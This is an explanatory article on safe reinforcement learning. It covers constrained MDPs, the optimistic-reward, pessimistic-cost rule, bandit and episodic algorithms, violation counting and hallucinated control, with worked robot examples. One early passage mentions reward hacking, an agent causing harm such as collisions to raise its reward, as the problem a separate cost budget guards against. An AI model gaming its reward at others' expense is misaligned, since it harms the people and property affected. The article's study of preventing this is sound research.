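# Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost in safe reinforcement learning

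## What does it mean to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes in response and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the task is going. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, that measures harm done along the way, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. This is difficult because the agent has to stay within the limit while it is still learning how its environment works.

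An agent that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost estimates the two separately for each course of action. It uses the highest reward consistent with the evidence so far, and the highest cost consistent with that evidence.

### Reward, cost and budget

Suppose a robot has to cross a cluttered room. For this kind of task, *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reward equal to the negative distance to the destination and a cost of 1 for each collision with an obstacle. At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its position and speed) and takes an action $a_t$. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule, sometimes partly random, that it uses to choose an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task and lasts $T$ steps, after which the environment resets. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the total cost is the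 sum of the costs.

The same policy can produce different totals on different attempts, because wheels slip and sensors are noisy. So the quantities that matter are expected totals. They depend on the policy and on the dynamics $f$, the function that maps a state and an action to the next state (plus some random noise):

$$J_r(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

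Write $f^*$ for the true dynamics and $d$ for the *budget*, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur per episode. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d.$$

This is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

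If each collision only subtracts a penalty from the reward, the reward for a fast enough crossing can outweigh the penalty for a crash. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a separate cost budget stops the agent from causing harm to improve its performance, which is one form of what AI safety researchers call reward hacking.

The budget applies to an average, so a budget of 3 collisions does not forbid an episode with 7. But a small budget does limit how often anything bad happens. If each step in a harmful state costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, at most one episode in ten can contain such a step. Averaging also means that the best policy may have to be random, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Suppose a fast route costs 5, a slow one costs 1, and the budget is 3. Choosing between them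 with a fair coin costs 3 on average and earns more reward than always taking the slow route.

### What the agent does not know

If the agent knew $f^*$, this would be a planning problem. It doesn't, so it learns a *world model*, which predicts the next state, and often reward and cost, from the current state and action. The model may need to capture more for safety than for the task. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose between safe actions.

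The model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the environment itself, which more data do not remove. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as the agent gathers more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give fifty-fifty odds on both, but a dictionary would settle only the second. The robot's uncertainty about a wheel that slips on one step in ten is aleatoric, while its uncertainty about whether the dark patch by the door is carpet or wet tile is epistemic.

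More data helps only if it comes from the right place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example in which a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and measurements can be taken in two places. In the first place, every measurement is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. In the second, the measurement equals the bit. A million samples from the first place leave the uncertainty about the second unchanged, while one sample from the second removes it. The paper is about prediction in general, but the same applies to a robot that always takes the left-hand corridor and so collects no data from any other.

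How does an agent keep track of what it doesn't know? The Bayesian way is to start with a probability for every candidate model and to reweight these probabilities as data come in. The result is the *posterior*, a distribution over models given the data. The agent can also keep a *plausible model set*, which contains all the models that the data so far do not rule out at a chosen confidence level. After $n$ episodes it usually has this form:

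$$\mathcal{M}_n = \big\{ f : |f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a \big\}.$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the model's best prediction, $\sigma_n$ is its epistemic uncertainty about that prediction, and $\beta_n$ sets how many multiples of $\sigma_n$ to allow. If the best prediction puts the robot 2.0 metres from the wall at the next step, with $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and $\beta_n = 2$, then every model that predicts a distance between 1.8 and 2.2 metres stays in the set. The band is narrower where the robot has driven more.

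The set is only useful if it contains the truth. A *calibrated model* is one whose stated error bounds contain the truth with the stated probability. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives the everyday version, in which outcomes should fall inside a 90% interval about 90% of the time. The paper also notes that the intervals of Bayesian neural networks often fail this test. Safe exploration needs a stricter condition, such as the one in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020), which assumes that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true dynamics lie within the bounds for every state, action and episode at once. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since absurdly wide bounds always contain the truth. But with bounds that wide,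 nearly every policy might crash as far as the agent can tell. Good bounds are therefore also tight, a property that Kuleshov and colleagues call sharpness.

### The rule

With these pieces in place the *optimistic-pessimistic rule* takes one line:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, state it in this form, as the basis for LAMBDA, an agent that learns from camera images. It is easiest to read from the inside out:

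- For a given policy, search the plausible model set for the model under which the policy earns most. That return is the *optimistic reward estimate*.
- Search the set again, separately, for the model under which the policy costs most. That cost is the *pessimistic cost estimate*.
- Keep the policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within budget. They form the *safe set*.
- From the safe set, run the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

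Both inner operations are maxima, and the one over cost is called pessimistic only because cost is bad. Sign conventions vary between papers. Efroni and colleagues minimise their objective, so for them optimism means taking a low estimate. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) computes its pessimistic estimates as minima, as pessimism requires when more of a quantity is better.

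The two searches can also use different models. The rule may evaluate a policy's return in a model where the patch by the door is carpet and its collisions in a model where the patch is wet tile, even though the patch can't be both. The expectation inside each $J$ averages over aleatoric randomness within a single model, whereas the maxima run across models and so take the extremes of epistemic uncertainty only. Pessimism here therefore means using the highest expected cost under any plausible model, not the cost of the unluckiest possible episode.

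If the model is calibrated, then $f^*$ is in $\mathcal{M}_n$, so a policy's true cost can't exceed its maximum cost over the set. If that maximum is within budget, the policy is safe. If $f^*$ is not in the set, this argument doesn't guarantee safety.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, had already developed a version for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Their agent adds a margin to its estimates of the reward and cost of each action in each state, and the margin shrinks as the agent tries that action in that state more often. They trace the idea to constrained bandits, one-step problems where the agent picks among options with unknown rewards and costs.

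The rule can extend what an agent knows to be safe, but it needs a safe starting point. At first the agent has hardly any data, so its pessimistic cost estimates are very high and the safe set may be empty. Liu and colleagues therefore give the agent a *strictly safe policy*, one whose true expected cost is below the budget by a positive margin. The agent runs only this policy until its pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost drops below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the budget. The *ACTSAFE* algorithm likewise assumes an initial set of safe policies, which might come from a simulator or from demonstrations.

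### Three policies, three models

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Three models are consistent with the data, all equally likely, and the agent must commit to one of three policies. The cost budget is 3.

| Policy | Return under models 1, 2, 3 | Cost under models 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 2.5 |
| C | 9, 11, 14 | 1, 2, 5 |

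There are five natural ways to turn these numbers into a decision. Each cell below gives the estimated return, then the estimated cost.

| Reward estimate, cost estimate | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, average | 5, 1 | 4.67, 1.83 | 11.33, 2.67 | C |
| Optimistic, optimistic | 5, 1 | 8, 1 | 14, 1 | C |
| Pessimistic, pessimistic | 5, 1 | 2, 2.5 | 9, 5 (over budget) | A |
| Average, pessimistic | 5, 1 | 4.67, 2.5 | 11.33, 5 (over budget) | A |
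| Optimistic, pessimistic | 5, 1 | 8, 2.5 | 14, 5 (over budget) | B |

Only the last row picks B. (The ban on mixing policies matters here. A coin toss between A and C has a pessimistic cost estimate of exactly 3 and an optimistic reward estimate of 9.5, so it would beat B.)

There is one chance in three that policy C's true cost is 5, but averaging hides this because the other two models, in which C stays within budget, pull the mean down to 2.67. Averaging over both kinds of uncertainty is nonetheless common. Curi and colleagues observe that most algorithms separate the two kinds when they learn the model and then ignore the distinction when they choose the policy. An agent that is optimistic about both reward and cost also chooses C, because it assumes the cost is 1. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) points out the flaw in this approach, which is that a policy can meet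 the budget in the optimistic model and break it in the true one. Efroni and colleagues accept that their agents may break constraints while learning, and they bound the accumulated violation. The approach is still in use, for instance in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the exploring policy pairs an upper bound on reward with a lower bound on cost. An agent that runs C learns a great deal, since each model predicts a different result for it, but if model 3 is the true one, the agent goes 2 over budget in each of those episodes.

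Policy A carries no risk, but all three models make the same prediction about it, so running it teaches the agent nothing about B or C, however often it is repeated. Someone who keeps sampling from the wrong place in Young's construction has the same problem. The rule in the fourth row of the table treats cost exactly as the optimistic-pessimistic rule does, but the agent still gets stuck on A because B's average return of 4.67 falls just short of A's 5. Curi and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated pendulum that the agent had to swing upright, with a penalty on effort. Averaged over the models, the expected reward for swinging up didn't outweigh the penalty, so the agent that maximised average return left the pendulum hanging.

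Policy B stays within budget under every model, but it risks a low return. Under model 1 it earns 2, which is 3 less than A. The models make different predictions about B, so although each episode is noisy, a few are enough to tell which model is right. If it is model 1 or model 2, the agent learns that C costs only 1 or 2, so C enters the safe set and the agent can then earn 9 or 11. If it is model 3, C is dangerous, and B, with a return of 8, is the best safe policy. Policy A isn't the best safe policy under any of the three models. Averaged over the models, an episode of B earns a third of a point less than an episode of A, but learning which model is right raises the return of every later episode from 5 to about 9.3.

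The rule's success in this example depends on the numbers chosen. If B's return under model 3 were 4.5 instead of 8, the rule would go back to A and stay there, even though B would be just as safe and would still distinguish the models. We therefore need to explain why it helps an agent to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, and when the two conflict, so that the optimism no longer leads the agent to the data that would relax its pessimism.

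## Why should errors about reward and errors about cost be treated differently?

An agent with little data will misjudge most policies, but it can choose whether its estimates err too high or too low. The optimistic-pessimistic rule tends to overestimate both a policy's reward and its cost. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens after a mistake, and mainly on whether the agent then collects the data that would correct it.

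### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose the robot can cross the room by a familiar route, which has a reward of 5 and a cost of 1, or by a shortcut it has never taken. Its cost budget is 3. The table lists four mistakes it could make about the shortcut. In the last two rows, the shortcut has a higher reward than the familiar route, and the robot correctly predicts this.

| Mistake | Truth | Estimate | What the robot does | What happens to the estimate |
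|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return too high | Earns 4 | 8 | Takes the shortcut | Falls to 4, and the robot goes back to its old route |
| Return too low | Earns 8 | 4 | Stays on the familiar route | Stays at 4 |
| Cost too low | Costs 5 | 2 | Takes the shortcut | Rises to 5, after several episodes over budget |
| Cost too high | Costs 2 | 5 | Stays on the familiar route | Stays at 5 |

If ten trips are enough to correct an estimate, the robot loses 10 points in all by overestimating the shortcut's return. If it underestimates the return, it loses 3 points per episode for as long as it works, or 3,000 points over a thousand episodes. The argument for optimism about reward is that a robot that overestimates the return will take the shortcut and correct its mistake, whereas one that underestimates it will stay away and keep the wrong estimate.

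When the robot underestimates a cost, it also discovers its error, but it does so by colliding with things. Ten trips at 5 collisions each put it 20 collisions over budget, which is the harm the budget was meant to prevent. This is the argument for pessimism about cost, and the drawback is the mistake in the last row. When the robot overestimates a cost, it does no immediate damage, but it stays off the shortcut and never learns that it was safe.

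The robot can sometimes correct such a mistake because policies overlap. If another safe route crosses part of the same floor, driving it improves the world model there, and the pessimistic cost estimate for the shortcut may drop below 3 without the robot taking it. Optimism about reward can help, since it favours safe policies whose outcome is still uncertain over ones the robot already understands.

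The argument also assumes that excess cost is worse than lost reward. Twenty collisions may be acceptable for a route that earns more for years if each one only scuffs a bumper, but not if they injure people. Much of the difference between the methods below is in how they weigh excess cost against lost reward.

### Origins in bandits

Researchers used optimism about reward before they paired it with pessimism about cost. They call it *optimism in the face of uncertainty* and developed much of its theory on one-step bandit problems. A well-known example is UCB1, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. It scores each option by its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the agent tries the option more often, then picks the option with the highest score.

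A short piece of algebra shows why this works. Let $\pi^*$ be the best safe policy, $\pi_k$ the policy that the agent runs in episode $k$, $J_r$ a policy's true return and $\tilde J_r$ its optimistic estimate. The regret in episode $k$ splits into two parts:

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k) = \underbrace{J_r(\pi^*) - \tilde J_r(\pi_k)}_{\text{missed opportunity}} + \underbrace{\tilde J_r(\pi_k) - J_r(\pi_k)}_{\text{overrating}}.$$

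Without a constraint, the missed opportunity can't be positive, because the optimistic estimate for $\pi^*$ is at least its true return, and the agent picks the policy $\pi_k$ with the highest optimistic estimate. So all the regret comes from overrating the policies the agent runs, and running them reduces the overrating.

This reasoning fails under a safety constraint. If the pessimistic cost estimate rules out $\pi^*$, then $\pi_k$ only has to beat the remaining policies, and the missed opportunity can be positive. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) calls this term, which measures the loss from overestimating cost, the "regret of safety".

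The learner minimises a loss, such as the running cost of a power grid, while keeping a second quantity under a limit in every round. Both quantities depend on the same unknown parameters. The learner follows the optimistic-pessimistic rule, with low loss in place of high reward.

Before applying the rule, Amani and colleagues' algorithm chooses at random for a while among options that are safe whatever the parameters turn out to be. In one simulated problem, regret grew much faster without this random phase. The length of the phase depends on how close the best safe option's cost is to the limit. If the cost is below the limit by an amount the learner knows, a short phase is enough, and regret over $K$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{K}$, the same rate as without any limit. If the cost is exactly at the limit, even a slight overestimate rules the option out, and the bound on regret worsens to $K^{2/3}$.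 Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. In both cases, the average regret per round goes to zero as $K$ grows.

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) removes the random phase. It assumes that the agent knows one option whose cost $c_0$ is below the budget $d$, and it makes the margin on reward wider than the margin on cost, so that optimism about reward makes up for the options that pessimism about cost rules out. With $m$ options and $K$ rounds, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{mK}/(d-c_0)$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

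The gap $d-c_0$ determines how often the agent can try an unknown option. The constraint applies to the expected cost of a policy, so the agent can mix the unknown option with the known one. If the budget is 0.2, the known option costs 0.1, and the unknown option could cost as much as 1, the agent can pick the unknown option in one round out of 9. If the known option costs 0.19, it can do so in only one round out of 81, and learning takes far longer.

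Some of this extra regret is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm for their problem can guarantee regret below the order of $\max\big(\sqrt{mK},\, 1/(d-c_0)^2\big)$. Over many rounds the first term is larger, and it doesn't depend on the gap $d-c_0$. So the lower bound leaves open whether a better algorithm could make a small gap add regret only once, at the start, instead of multiplying regret throughout.

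*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), an extended version of this work, replaces $1/(d-c_0)$ with $(1-r_0)/(d-c_0)$, where $r_0$ is the reward of the known safe option and 1 is the highest possible reward. The new numerator is small when the safe option is already good, because the agent then loses little reward while it relies on that option.

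### C-UCRL: the rule with states

In a bandit, the agent's choice has no effect on the situation it faces next. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) extended the rule to problems with states, calling it "optimism in the face of reward uncertainty; pessimism in the face of cost uncertainty". They still simplified the problem by assuming that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about rewards and costs. Their example is a Mars rover that can predict where a command will take it but not how hazardous that place is.

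The C-UCRL algorithm works in episodes of growing length. Episode $k$ begins with $h$ steps of a safe baseline policy. The agent then averages the rewards and costs it has seen for each state and action, adds a margin to both, and solves for the policy that maximizes the inflated reward while keeping the inflated cost within budget. It runs that policy for the remaining $(k-1)h$ steps. The budget limits the long-run average cost per step.

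With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that C-UCRL runs is within budget. The regret bound grows as the 3/4 power of the number of steps because of how the episodes are scheduled. Each episode adds another $h$ baseline steps, so by episode $k$ the agent has seen every state and action a number of times proportional to $k$. Its errors and its regret per step are then of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. Episode $k$ lasts $kh$ steps, so it adds regret of order $\sqrt{k}$, and the regret over $K$ episodes is of order $K^{3/2}$. Since $K$ episodes take about $hK^2/2$ steps, this is of the order of the number of steps to the power 3/4.

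In a simulated problem with two options, the best policy within budget picks the more rewarding option 75% of the time. C-UCRL started from a baseline that picked each option half the time, and the average rate at which it picked the more rewarding option rose but never went above 75%.

The approach's weakness is its baseline policy, which must be safe but must also occasionally visit every state and try every action, because the regret bound relies on the baseline rather than on optimism to supply data. A rover, for example, would need a safe policy that occasionally drives into every hazard on the map. Efroni and colleagues object that such strong requirements make the approach impractical. Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP algorithm later dropped the assumption of known transitions and reduced regret to the square root of the number of episodes, still with zero violation, but it also needs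 a known safe policy.

### Optimism about cost as well

Efroni and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists, but not that anyone can supply one. In each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP searches for a policy and a single plausible model that together give the best performance within budget, using the lowest plausible cost for every state and action. When the bounds hold, the search never rules out the true best policy as over budget, because its optimistic cost is no higher than its true cost. Optimism about both reward and cost therefore removes the regret of safety, and an overestimated cost can't keep the agent away from a good policy.

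In exchange, the agent may exceed the budget while it learns, by at most the error in its optimistic cost estimate. Running the policy reduces this error. For instance, if the excess in episode $k$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$, it adds up to about 200 over 10,000 episodes but is only 0.01 in the last one. Efroni and colleagues prove that total violation and reward regret over $K$ episodes both grow at most as $\sqrt{K}$.

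Allowing some violations during learning is the better choice for some tasks. A company can tolerate slightly overspending an advertising budget in its first weeks, and it may have no safe policy to start from. Efroni and colleagues also say that algorithms which guarantee at least baseline performance at all times do poorly in practice because they are too conservative. But allowing violations is a poor choice when a single one can wreck a robot, because a total violation that grows as $\sqrt{K}$ has no upper limit and the largest violations come early, when the agent knows least.

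### Violations that cancel out

The guarantee for OptCMDP counts only the episodes that go over budget. Many other guarantees let cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. The two ways of counting, weak and strong, differ by one operation:

$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k, f^*) - d\big), \qquad V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big\{0,\; J_c(\pi_k, f^*) - d\big\}.$$

Suppose an agent has a cost budget of 3 per episode and alternates between a policy that costs 5 and one that costs 1. After 1,000 episodes, its weak violation, which lets episodes under budget offset those over it, is 0, although it was 2 over budget in 500 of them. Its strong violation, which counts only the overruns, is 1,000. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall, where driving too carefully in the next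 episode doesn't undo the crash.

A budget on expected cost already allows an agent to choose between the same two policies by coin toss, and over many episodes this agent has about as many collisions as the alternating agent. But before each episode the coin-tossing agent has an expected cost of 3, while the alternating agent has an expected cost of 5 in every second episode. If each episode is a different patient, half of the patients get a treatment that is over the limit. Weak counting also allows the harm to be concentrated in one episode, because a hundred episodes with no cost can offset one that is 300 over budget.

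This problem affects the most widely used methods. OptCMDP has to solve a linear program whose size grows with the square of the number of states, so practitioners usually prefer *primal-dual* methods, which maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. These methods raise the weight $\lambda$ after an episode over budget and lower it after an episode under budget. The policy is therefore too risky while the weight is low and too cautious while it is high, and only the average settles down. Efroni and colleagues could prove only weak bounds for their two methods of this type. Müller and colleagues argue that the swings are real and not just a gap in the proofs, since other researchers have observed them in practice.

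To damp the swings, Müller and colleagues reward the policy for staying random and pull the Lagrange multiplier towards zero at every update. They prove that strong regret and strong violation then grow slightly more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), which aims for $\sqrt{K}$ with a related method, gives their rate as $K^{0.93}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 380,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{K}$.

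Liu and colleagues' OptPess-PrimalDual algorithm is a compromise for agents that know the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It uses optimistic cost estimates but tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks over time. Total violation then stays below a constant however long the agent learns, which is much better than $\sqrt{K}$ growth. However, they count violation the weak way, so the constant doesn't limit how far over budget a single episode can go.

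### When the budget is uncertain too

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its cost limit. Zuo and He (2025) drop this assumption in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*. For example, a self-driving car may enter a country with different traffic laws, and nobody knows the safe dose of a new drug in advance. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the limit from noisy observations, using only the most recent fraction $\gamma$ of episodes, where $\gamma$ is fixed, in case the limit changes over time. It then sets the limit at either the strict or the lenient end of the error bounds, so pessimism and optimism can be compared within one algorithm.

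The table gives the main terms of their bounds for a single constraint, as multiples of $T^2\sqrt{K}$, where $T$ is the number of steps per episode. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different transitions are possible. The constant $\rho$ is the reward that a strictly safe policy gives up, divided by the slack it leaves under the strict limit. The constant $\rho'$ is the same ratio with the slack under the lenient limit.

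| Limit | Reward regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (strict) | $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}} + (1+\rho)\sqrt{SA/\gamma}$ | $(1+1/\rho)\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}} + \sqrt{SA/\gamma}$ |
| Optimistic (lenient) | $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}} + (1+\rho')$ | $(1+1/\rho')\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}} + \sqrt{SA/\gamma} + 1$ |

Zuo and He conclude that strict limits reduce violations but raise reward regret, while lenient limits do the opposite. The bounds support the claim about regret. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 1$, the strict limit multiplies the second term of the regret bound by 20, apart from the change in $\rho$. The bounds give much weaker support for the claim about violations. Apart from $\rho$, the two violation bounds differ only by the 1 at the end, and an upper bound can't show which version violates the limit less in practice.

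The pessimistic version of SPOT still has violations because it is pessimistic only about the limit. It estimates optimistically how well a policy meets that limit, and like other primal-dual methods, it adjusts the weight on the constraint from episode to episode. Zuo and He also measure violation in the weak sense. The pessimistic version of SPOT therefore differs from the optimistic-pessimistic rule, which gets its safety from pessimism about the whole cost of a policy.

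### When no more data will come

The argument for optimism about reward depends on the agent having later episodes in which to use what it has learned. In offline learning, the agent has no such episodes. It uses a fixed set of recorded data to pick a policy, which it never updates. It therefore never corrects an overestimated return, and it keeps losing reward to that error just as it would to an underestimate. Optimism makes this worse because the highest optimistic estimates often belong to the policies that the data cover least.

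In the earlier three-policy example, policy B earns slightly less than policy A on average, but what the agent learns from B makes up for the lost reward. If the agent has to choose once and never learn again, it can't use that information. A is then the better choice, and optimism about reward leads the agent to choose the wrong policy.

Pessimism about cost doesn't depend on later episodes in this way. With a calibrated model, a policy in the safe set is safe whether or not the agent learns anything from running it. Underestimating a cost does more damage offline than during online learning, because the agent incurs the cost every time it runs the policy and never corrects the estimate.

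## How does an agent compute the best and worst outcomes its model allows?

In the example with policies A, B and C, there were only three plausible models, so we could read the optimistic reward estimate and the pessimistic cost estimate from a table. A robot's world model gives a band of possible next states for each state and action, and every function that stays inside the bands is plausible. Suppose we divide the robot's states and actions into 1,000 cells and allow only the bottom, middle and top of the band in each cell. That gives $3^{1000}$ models, and the agent would have to search them again for every new policy. With continuous states and actions, there are infinitely many plausible models.

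Curi and colleagues call this joint search over policies and models intractable in general. An earlier algorithm, GP-UCRL, has a proven regret bound for continuous states, but Chowdhury and Gopalan, who designed it, acknowledge that it is intractable to implement. "GP" stands for Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best prediction and an uncertainty for every input. The uncertainty is lower near inputs it has data for.

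### Hallucinated control

The agent can avoid the search because the plausible model set limits the next state separately for each state and action. Choosing a model therefore means choosing one point within each band. A simulation needs points only for the states it reaches, so it can choose them one at a time, just as a controller chooses an action at each step based on the current state.

H-UCRL (Hallucinated Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm that Curi and colleagues built on this idea, writes every plausible model as

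$$f_\eta(s,a) = \mu_n(s,a) + \beta_n\, \sigma_n(s,a)\, \eta(s,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta(s,a) \le 1.$$

The next state is the mean prediction if $\eta = 0$, the top of the band if $\eta = 1$, and the bottom if $\eta = -1$. When the state has several components, such as position and speed, $\eta$ has one entry for each. Searching over all such $\eta$ covers all the plausible models and no others.

Once we fix a policy, the action depends only on the state, and so does $\eta$. It is then just a second policy, one that controls the model's errors instead of the robot's motors. Curi and colleagues call it *hallucinated control*. A robot with 6 motors and 17 state variables has 23 controls in the simulation, and a standard planner can optimise them all together. Learning proceeds in a loop:

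1. Fit the world model to all the data so far.
2. In simulation, train one neural network for $\pi$ and another for $\eta$ to maximise the return.
3. In the real environment, refine both at every step with a planner that looks a short way ahead, then carry out the real action and discard the imaginary one.
4. Add the new data and start again.

The imaginary controls carry no penalty on effort, and their strength is proportional to the model's uncertainty, $\sigma_n$. As data come in, $\sigma_n$ shrinks, so the imaginary controls have less effect and the simulated trajectory approaches the real one. The method only needs bounds that are correct one step ahead, which it applies repeatedly to build long trajectories.

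### Two steps down a corridor

Suppose a robot stands at 0 metres in a corridor. Its target is at 2 metres, and a staircase begins at 2.5 metres. After each step, it receives a reward equal to minus its distance from the target, and a cost of 1 if it is past 2.5 metres. The policy commands it to move forward 1 metre, twice. The world model predicts that the robot moves as commanded. The model's uncertainty $\sigma$ is 0.1 in the first half metre, where the robot has often driven, and 0.2 beyond it. With $\beta = 2$, the bands are ±0.2 and then ±0.4. We ignore random noise.

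| Imaginary control | Position after step 1 | Position after step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\eta = 0$) | 1.0 | 2.0 | Return −1.0, cost 0 |
| Maximises reward | 1.2 ($\eta = 1$) | 2.0 ($\eta = -0.5$) | Return −0.8 |
| Maximises cost | 1.2 ($\eta = 1$) | 2.6 ($\eta = 1$) | Cost 1 |

In the reward-maximising run, $\eta$ first pushes the robot forward as far as the band allows and then holds it back so that it stops on the target. In the cost-maximising run, $\eta$ pushes forward both times and the robot ends on the stairs. From 1.2 metres, the same command leads to 2.0 in one run and 2.6 in the other, which no single model can predict. The full rule therefore needs two imaginary controllers:

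$$\max_{\pi}\; \max_{\eta_r}\; J_r(\pi, f_{\eta_r}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\eta_c}\; J_c(\pi, f_{\eta_c}) \le d.$$

If the agent used only $\eta_r$ and measured the cost in the same simulation, it would find a cost of 0 and wrongly conclude that the policy is safe under every plausible model.

With a budget of 0.5, the policy is outside the safe set. A slower policy commands 1 metre and then 0.8. It ends no further than $1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.4$ metres, so its pessimistic cost estimate is 0. Its optimistic reward estimate is also −0.8, because the robot may reach 1.2 metres in the first step and the target in the second. The agent runs the slower policy and gathers data on the less familiar stretch of floor. If the new data halves both uncertainties, the faster policy ends at 2.3 metres at worst and enters the safe set.

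In a real problem, the agent trains both controllers by trial and error in simulation, and it may not find the best $\eta$. This is fairly harmless for reward, since the estimate is just less optimistic than it should be. For cost, the agent underestimates the worst case, so an unsafe policy may look safe even though the true dynamics are inside the bands.

### When effort has a price

Curi and colleagues tested the optimistic half of this method, without a cost budget, on simulated robots. The reward was a term for being in a good state minus $\rho$ times a penalty on effort. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among five neural networks (an *ensemble*). They compared H-UCRL with greedy planning, which maximises the average return over the plausible models, and with *posterior sampling* (or Thompson sampling), which draws one model at the start of each episode and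 plans as if it were true.

In the pendulum task described earlier, the agent earns a reward only near the top. All three methods learned the swing-up when there was no penalty on effort. With a penalty of $\rho = 0.1$, greedy planning succeeded only some of the time, and at $\rho = 0.2$ only H-UCRL succeeded. In a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the penalty was also 0.2. H-UCRL found the swing-up after the fifth episode, while posterior sampling found it in only one run, after the thirty-fifth episode.

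Optimism made no difference when a seven-jointed arm had to reach for a target or push an object to one. The reward in those tasks rises smoothly as the distance shrinks, so an agent can improve without exploring much. When Curi and colleagues rewarded the reaching arm only near the target, H-UCRL outperformed the others, particularly with larger penalties. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, H-UCRL learned faster at every penalty, including zero.

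The failure of posterior sampling surprised Curi and colleagues, because the method has good theoretical guarantees, and they tested several explanations. They ruled out the possibility that the networks had come to agree with each other. Larger ensembles helped little. At $\rho = 0.1$, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each learned the swing-up in one run out of five, and at $\rho = 0.2$ none did. The most informative test used the five networks from an H-UCRL run. After the first episode, no policy optimised for any one of these networks could swing the pendulum up in that network's simulation, but a policy using hallucinated control could do so in the simulation of the same ensemble.

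The likely reason is that one network's predictions are optimistic about the first part of the swing and another's about the second. H-UCRL can pick a different outcome within the band at each step, whereas posterior sampling keeps one network for the whole episode. Curi and colleagues estimate that if $B$ networks are varied enough for one step, $N$ steps require $B^N$. If five networks are enough for one step, two steps require 25 and ten require nearly 10 million. This matters for safe exploration too, since agents such as LAMBDA sample a few whole models instead of using $\eta$.

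### The price of a long episode

The regret bound for H-UCRL over $K$ episodes of $T$ steps is of order

$$(L_\sigma\, \beta_K)^{T}\, \sqrt{K\, T^3\, I_K}.$$

Here $L_\sigma$ limits how sharply the model's uncertainty can change between states. The term $I_K$ is the largest sum of squared uncertainties the agent could encounter in $K$ episodes. If the model never generalises from its data, $I_K$ grows in proportion to $K$ and the bound is useless. For Gaussian processes with common smoothness assumptions, $I_K$ grows much more slowly, and the average regret per episode goes to zero.

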